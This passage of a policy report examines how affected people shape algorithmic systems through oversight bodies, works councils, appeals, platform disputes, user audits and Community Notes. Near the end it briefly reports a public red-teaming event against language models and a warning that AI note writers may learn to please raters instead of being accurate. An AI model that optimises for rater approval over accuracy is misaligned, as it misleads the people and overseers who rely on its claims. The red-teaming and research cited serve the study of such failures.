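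A year later the city council extended the contract. Tawana Petty, an organiser, had testified that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. James Tate, a council member, explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every possible tool to bring about justice.

A 2021 ordinance gave residents more influence over future purchases. The police now need a public hearing and a council vote before they deploy new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances" (emergencies). Some exception is reasonable, because police may need a tool within hours. But Petty objected that the police would define the emergency themselves and that the council could approve extensions in closed session. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match, won stricter limits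 on the technology through a lawsuit. In a 2024 settlement, the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone.

Oakland's residents won a say over surveillance technology before the city buys it. After a campaign against a surveillance centre planned for the port and the city, Oakland set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under a later ordinance, the city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are protected. The council can reject the commission's advice, but the police cannot lawfully skip the review. In 2019, with the commission's support, Oakland banned city departments from using facial recognition.

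Official reports describe the system as working and count the purchases that have gone through review. Critics say the city has not always complied. In 2021 Secure Justice, a non-profit led by the commission's chair, sued, alleging that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to provide documents the commission had requested. The commission's nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff to gather information or follow up when a department did not answer.

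### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena's explanation for why participation so often changes little is what they call the legibility trap. They borrow the idea of legibility from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify society into categories they can administer. The trap has three parts:

1. An agency accounts for its actions through records, such as the number of meetings held.
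2. It fixes the categories for recording public input before anyone gives any.
3. The objections that would limit it most, such as a demand not to use the system at all, do not fit those categories.

If the city with the benefits tool gave claimants a form headed "suggestions for improvement", it could count 200 suggestions and report a successful consultation. An objection such as "do not score us" would not count as a suggestion. A better facilitator or a longer form would not help unless the city had agreed beforehand that the consultation could end in a decision not to score claimants.

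To test the idea, the two researchers read 22 documents, eight about Allegheny and seven each about Detroit and Oakland. Most were official documents, such as contracts, evaluations, police policies and ordinances, and the rest included community groups' papers and a radio station's report. The researchers noted whether affected people spoke in their own words, how the text described their input, how officials justified the decision, where in the document the public's views appeared, and what people had said elsewhere that the document left out. Allegheny's text, for example, describes engagement as something the county has already done, while Oakland's requires the council to wait for it.

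This method can show how officials wrote about participation, but not why they made their decisions. A council that seriously considers an objection and rejects it may leave much the same record as one that never listened. Detroit's council may have extended the contract because its members feared crime or expected voters to approve, regardless of how the clerk recorded Petty's words. The researchers interviewed nobody, and they resolved coding disagreements through discussion but did not report how often they had agreed.

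Pandey and Saxena also chose the three cases because they differed, and only Oakland partly escaped the trap. They attribute this to four features: a power to refuse written into law beforehand, an oversight body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the city, and yearly reports. With only one partial success, nobody can tell which of these mattered. Oakland also had experienced campaigners with legal expertise and a council willing to pass the ordinance, and the same politics could have produced the ban on facial recognition without a commission. Oakland's ordinance also has an exception for urgent circumstances, so such an exception cannot explain why Detroit turned out differently.

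Amsterdam does not fit the theory neatly, because the claimants' demand to stop the project was legible to the city, but the council had no power to enforce it. The city recorded the demand and still describes it on its website. It acted on the part that was compatible with the project, by removing variables, and overrode the rest.

### German works councils

Pandey and Saxena point out that early participatory design in Scandinavia relied on trade unions, whose power did not depend on the employer's goodwill. German law gives works councils comparable power. Employees can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever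 the employer intends, so it can cover ordinary office software that logs each person's activity.

If the employer and the council cannot agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. If the employer goes ahead anyway, the council can ask a court to stop it. Council members do this work during paid hours, and the employer covers the council's costs. Since 2021, the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess AI, so the council does not have to prove that it needs one.

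A January 2024 case in the Hamburg Labour Court shows the limits of this right. An employer had let staff use ChatGPT in a web browser with their own accounts, and had published rules for using it. The works council wanted to negotiate first and asked the court to make the employer block the service. The court refused. The employer could not see who used ChatGPT, when or for what, so it was not monitoring anyone through it. The council had also already agreed to terms for the browser. The rules concerned how people did their work, which an employer may decide alone. Company accounts with logs that managers could read would probably have needed the council's agreement.

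The right therefore covers tools that monitor employees, whether or not they use AI. A works council could delay a tool that records how fast caseworkers process files, but section 87 gives it no similar power over a tool that scores only claimants. Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council.

### When involvement is feasible

The cases suggest five conditions under which affected people can realistically influence a system:

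| Case | Identifiable group | Entry before purchase or design | Access to data | Paid time and staff | Power to delay or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Yes | No | Partial | Expenses and a secretary | No |
| Allegheny | Yes, but families absent from the record | Professionals only | Not recorded for families | No | No |
| Detroit, before 2021 | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Oakland | Partly | Yes | By law, but disputed | No full-time staff | Delay only |
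| German works councils | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over monitoring technology |

A group is easy to identify when an organisation already has a list of its members, as with claimants or employees. Facial recognition may affect anyone who walks past a camera, so campaign groups or appointed residents have to speak for the rest. Ombudsmen are another option. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* explains that Dutch municipal ombudsmen can investigate a city, which must cooperate, whereas civil society groups have no such authority. The study's eight participants mapped how a welfare tool worked, and their maps showed hazards that the public register did not, including applicants' inability to contest a wrong decision. None of the eight took part as a claimant, so the study cannot show whether claimants would have raised the same concerns.

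A system becomes harder to refuse as the project advances. By the time Amsterdam's claimants saw Smart Check, the team had worked on it for two years and naturally looked for ways to fix it. In the invented city, claimants should see the proposal before officials sign a contract, while the city can still choose to hire two more caseworkers instead.

Members also need data, because individual experience does not reveal patterns. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse Reports individual records, so the reporters designed tests, the city ran them, and the reporters received only the totals. They had to trust the city's figures, but they found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a pattern the city had not checked for. A claimants' panel could use the same arrangement, and a parent on it might well have thought to ask for that check. A public register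 does not replace this kind of testing. The entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use but still lists fairer treatment among its advantages and does not report the pilot's results.

Someone has to read the results and follow up on missing documents, which is hard to do unpaid in the evenings. Oakland's volunteers had stronger legal rights than Amsterdam's claimants but still could not get everything they asked for. When an employer must pay for a works council's time and experts, the employer cannot get its way just by waiting for the council to give up.

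The panel's power to refuse a tool could be temporary. The city's rules could keep the tool switched off until officials had answered the panel's objections in public and the elected council had voted. Amsterdam's elected council learned of the Smart Check pilot only in the month it was due to begin. It also helps to decide in advance who has the burden of proof. The city had made preventing discrimination a condition of the project, so an inconclusive result was enough to end it. The same result would have let the project continue if opponents had needed to prove discrimination.

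These conditions make influence possible but do not guarantee less harm. Nobody has compared similar panels with and without staff or the power to impose delays, and nobody measured whether people in these cases were better off overall.

### Cost, representation and conflicting interests

Paying 12 panel members €30 an hour for eight hours a month would cost about €35,000 a year, which is what Amsterdam paid the consultancy Deloitte for its work on Smart Check. A full-time assistant would probably cost more than the members. Amsterdam put its other spending on the project at roughly €500,000 and could have saved most of it by stopping earlier, though nobody knew then how the pilot would turn out. Officials may still object to the expense of a panel, and it is harder to justify for minor tools. The Dutch city in the register study listed 18 algorithmic systems in use, too many for a panel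 to examine closely, so it would make sense to start with those that can deprive someone of an income, a home or their liberty.

A more difficult objection is that the members may not represent the people they speak for. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients, but the council advising on their behalf had at most 15 seats, and the city reserved only a third of those for individual claimants. Van der Vliet had been campaigning since the 1970s. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Some claimants might have welcomed a tool that promised fewer home visits. Under amended rules for the new council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), the city aims to give claimants or their organisations at least six of up to 12 seats and may offer the others to former claimants, professionals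 and volunteers. Including these other members may improve the advice but make the council less representative.

How much it matters whether panel members are typical of the people affected depends on the panel's job. An unusual member can still be right that age is a poor sign of fraud, and officials can check the claim. But a panel that can stop a tool for everyone needs a stronger mandate, such as an election among claimants or a survey that tests whether others share its view. Experienced campaigners also have an advantage over a random sample, because they know the rules and are harder to put off.

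Affected groups can also want different things. When Amsterdam's developers reduced the bias against non-Western applicants, they increased the gap between full-time parents and other people. A panel can say which mistakes hurt most, but it has no special authority to shift them from migrants to parents. In Detroit, crime victims and residents under surveillance were both affected, and some people belonged to both groups. Tate's argument was a poor answer to Petty's point about race, but the victims' interest was real. An elected council is better placed to settle such conflicts than a panel drawn from one side, if the council must hear both sides and give its reasons.

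Reviewers' interests may conflict with those of the people whose cases they review. To measure catch rates and wrongful overrides, an employer has to record what each reviewer does, and a German works council can delay that kind of monitoring. Caseworkers reasonably fear that managers will use the records to set targets or dismiss people, but claimants have good reason to want careless review exposed. The two sides could agree that auditors will publish error rates for a whole team and managers will not see individual scores, but the city would then find it harder to identify a caseworker who approves everything.

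## Appeals, complaints and audits by users

Once a system is in use, the people it affects can catch errors that reviewers miss, because each of them knows their own case better than any reviewer could. But an organisation learns of these errors only if someone complains, and many people with good reason to complain never do.

### The complaint chain

Suppose the city's benefits tool leads to 1,000 wrong refusals. The percentages below are invented, and each applies to the people who got through the step before.

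| Step | Share who get through | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The person learns that a tool played a part | 50% | 500 |
| The person recognises an error | 50% | 250 |
| The person has the time and means to object | 40% | 100 |
| The objection reaches someone who can change the decision, and does | 60% | 60 |
| The city also corrects the tool | 20% | 12 |

None of the percentages looks disastrous, yet only 60 people get the right decision, and only 12 complaints lead to a repair.

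Twelve may be enough if a single fault caused all 1,000 errors, because the first successful complaint would get it fixed. Faults that affect few people are more likely to go unrepaired. Each affected person has a 1.2% chance of prompting a repair, so if a fault affects 20 people who act independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is only about 21%. It takes about 250 affected people to raise that chance to 95%. The city could improve the last step cheaply by searching for similar cases whenever it reverses a decision.

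Australia's automated Robodebt scheme spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly over the year, then demanded money back from people whose earnings had varied. In 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney ruled several times that this averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal against the rulings, but it kept using the method for more than two years, until it conceded a Federal Court case in late 2019.

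A valid complaint can also fail because the process takes too long or the person lacks the means to pursue it. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, described an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer used an algorithm that predicted she would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. She won her appeal, but it took more than a year.

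### What Medicare Advantage appeals reveal

That woman had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the American government's health insurance for older people. These plans often require a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research group KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

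Of every 1,000 denials, 115 led to an appeal. Insurers reversed about 93 of these and upheld 22, and nobody tested the other 885. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 were correct, to 97.8%, if none were. The reversal rate of about four-fifths among appeals cannot narrow this range, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

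Reversals can still establish a minimum error rate. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that selective appeals make this minimum too low but never too high. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, regardless of who appealed. A platform that had promised an error rate of 3% would have broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were mistaken.

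The argument requires the appeal to judge the same evidence by the same standard, which health insurance appeals often do not. Insurers reverse some denials after a missing document arrives. They may also reverse denials for tactical reasons, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), because any denial they uphold goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's public quality rating. So even 9.3% is not a firm minimum.

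A random sample of denials gives a better estimate of how many are wrong. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) had experts review 250 denials from one week in June 2019. About 13% of the denied requests, give or take four percentage points, met Medicare's coverage rules, so those denials were probably wrong. Yet more than 80% of appeals that year succeeded. Advisory Board (2022), a health care research firm, adds that insurers reversed about 3% of the sampled denials. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, roughly ten of every 13 wrongful denials still stood.

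In 2026 the inspector general published figures for care after a hospital stay, which KFF summarises. The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

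Appeals for nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as other appeals, but the share of all denials that were reversed was only slightly higher. Someone who saw only the success rates would greatly overestimate the difference.

The nursing home figures remain troubling because insurers reversed nearly every denial that was appealed. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary whose forecasting tool is the subject of the families' lawsuit, handled half of the nursing home requests. Insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, cites STAT's reporting that naviHealth uses AI, but the figures do not separate out the denials involving AI.

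KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in 2025. The new disclosure rules let insurers publish percentages without the number of appeals, so readers cannot calculate what share of all denials insurers reversed.

### Disputes with platforms in the European Union

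The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave harmful material up, first by complaining to the platform. Over two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested this way, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, in which 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints led to a reversal. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. The two companies may attract different complaints or judge them by different standards, so the gap does not show that TikTok makes more mistakes.

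Calculating a minimum error rate from reversals also requires the number of original decisions, which is itself uncertain. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that TikTok listed 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its rules in its report, but 169 million in the EU's public database. The reversals equal 2.8% of the first figure and 4.2% of the second. Neither percentage is a strict minimum, because some reversals concern older decisions or other kinds of action.

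The first step in the chain is also unreliable. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that platforms must tell users whether automation played a part in a restriction. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. If users received the same information, they could not have known that a decision was fully automated.

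Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, usually free of charge. Maynard counted only 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, but they probably lost many of these by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions by one of the largest of these bodies. In 72% of them, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the centre found for the user without reviewing it. When the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

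Dispute bodies' decisions do not bind platforms, so a user who wins a case may still see no change. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that complainants at User Rights, a German dispute body, eventually got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. Some of the paper's authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so both groups have an interest in wider use of the system.

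Organised groups can use these bodies more effectively than individuals can. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) reports that three European organisations sent more than 1,000 disputes about harmful posts to Appeals Centre Europe, which Hughes runs. The centre disagreed with the platforms in 68% of the disputes it reviewed. The disputes gave the organisations evidence of patterns they had already reported, but most of the posts stayed online.

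### Audits by users and communities

People can also test a system without waiting for it to harm them. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, use the title phrase for cases in which ordinary users notice a problem, alert others, test their suspicions together and sometimes get the system changed. Users can find faults that a developer did not think to look for. One company spent months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning software, then learned from users that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

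In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped photographs for previews seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. They posted test images and built on one another's results. Twitter had checked the software for bias before releasing it, but ran new tests and in May 2021 reported a difference of four percentage points in favour of white faces. Earlier that month, the company had stopped automatically cropping standard photographs on phones.

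Users had also complained that the software cropped out women. Shen and colleagues describe a picture of two men and two women in which it had removed both women's heads. Twitter's test, however, found that the software favoured women overall, by eight points. Striking examples are a good reason to investigate, but people share the ones that surprise them, so such examples cannot show how common a fault is or even which group it usually harms.

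The same caution applies to small businesses that accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that did not buy advertising. They compared their experiences, but none could see how Yelp treated businesses in general. The US Federal Trade Commission closed an inquiry into Yelp's practices in 2015 without taking action, which neither proves nor disproves the accusation.

Researchers have built tools to make such tests more systematic. For *WeAudit* (2025), 45 people spent three weeks looking for harmful patterns in AI image generators. Other users checked their reports, and ten people who work on generative AI in industry reviewed them in interviews. These interviews can help improve the reports, but they do not show whether a company would fix its model. The public can also help decide which faults to investigate first. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered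 Agents* (2026), 500 American adults compared pairs of cases in which AI agents' decisions had differed by demographic group. They made 8,010 choices, each time picking the case they thought more urgently needed review.

Public red-teaming events invite people to try to make a model fail. At the largest early event, held at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, 2,244 people tested models from eight companies. Judges accepted about 2,700 of some 17,500 conversations, or 15%, as successful attempts to produce faults such as false claims or leaked secrets. Because participants were trying to cause failures, this figure doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The companies received the results, but outsiders can seldom tell which later changes the results led to. Participants also chose among set challenges in short sessions, so the event was unlikely to reveal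 what happens to a benefit claimant when a model misreads their payslip.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers add corrections to posts, including posts with AI-generated images. Volunteers write the notes and rate one another's. A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide, so X uses a formula that looks for agreement across camps:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

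Software estimates these quantities from past ratings, and nobody is asked about their politics. The last term accounts for support that comes from a shared viewpoint, and X generally publishes a note only if its helpfulness score is high enough without that support.

Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to the other. If 95% of the first camp and 5% of the second find a note helpful, it gets 77 votes out of 100. A note that 70% of each camp find helpful gets only 70 votes but scores higher under the formula. The group-aware consensus in Anthropic's public constitution experiment also rewards agreement across groups.

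Published notes reduce sharing, but they usually appear late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues studied about 40,000 posts and reported in 2025 that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but by only 12% over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing came before the note. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found in 2025 that X had published fewer than a tenth of about 1.7 million notes. Some of the unpublished notes deserved to be rejected, but an accurate note on a divisive subject can also go unpublished because one side refuses to rate it as helpful.

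AI could help produce notes faster and for more posts. In July 2025, X began a pilot that let AI programs write notes, and in early 2026 it started testing AI drafts that volunteers rate and help improve. People still decide which notes appear. Haiwen Li and colleagues, some of them X employees, warned in 2025 that too many AI notes could overwhelm the raters, and that AI writers might learn to be persuasive rather than accurate. Models trained on human approval can similarly learn to please raters who cannot check their claims.

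### Legal rights and incident reports

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could strengthen the complaint process. It covers significant decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system, such as those used in hiring or public benefits. *Record Sufficiency* notes that people affected by these decisions have a right to learn what part the system played and what the decision was mainly based on. This could help them recognise an error, but it does not oblige the deployer to correct it. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules on which this right depends, so evidence of its use will take time to emerge.

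Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a national authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its inspections, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a new decision. A claimant who wants to recover rent money, for example, still needs an ordinary appeal.

Incident reports are meant to warn other people about a fault. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, has collected more than 1,000 cases since 2020, largely from news stories that members of the public submit. Developers can use it to look for failures in similar systems. Its totals don't measure how often AI causes harm, because they depend on what journalists cover, and an unexplained benefit refusal rarely makes the news. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires a state office to accept reports from the public as well as developers.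 This requirement covers only critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by loss of control over a model.

### Who is least likely to complain

People cannot complain about a system if they don't know it was used to judge them, and a rejected job applicant may never be told. Others know but are too ill, busy or short of money to wait for an answer. A family being investigated by child welfare staff may fear that objecting will count against them.

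Language can also be a barrier. Appeals Centre Europe accepts forms in seven of the EU's 24 official languages. Yet Lithuania and Slovakia, whose main languages are not among the seven, were among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. This may be partly because campaign groups file many disputes, and these groups can help people who would not complain alone.

An organisation's rules can also discourage people from complaining. Maynard found that YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions in half a year for repeated, clearly unfounded complaints. Some limit is reasonable because such complaints take up reviewers' time, but it may also deter users with a good case. It would be more troubling if an organisation learned to predict who will object. Company documents show that UnitedHealthcare explored using machine learning to flag cases likely to lead to an appeal.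 Such a tool would make it possible to deny care more readily to other patients, though the documents do not show that the company did so.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that checks based on appeals give less protection to groups that seldom appeal. The city could measure this by comparing complaints with the results of its random audit. If the audit finds the same error rate in two districts of equal size, but one sends 40 complaints and the other four, the city should help residents of the second district complain rather than assume they are satisfied.
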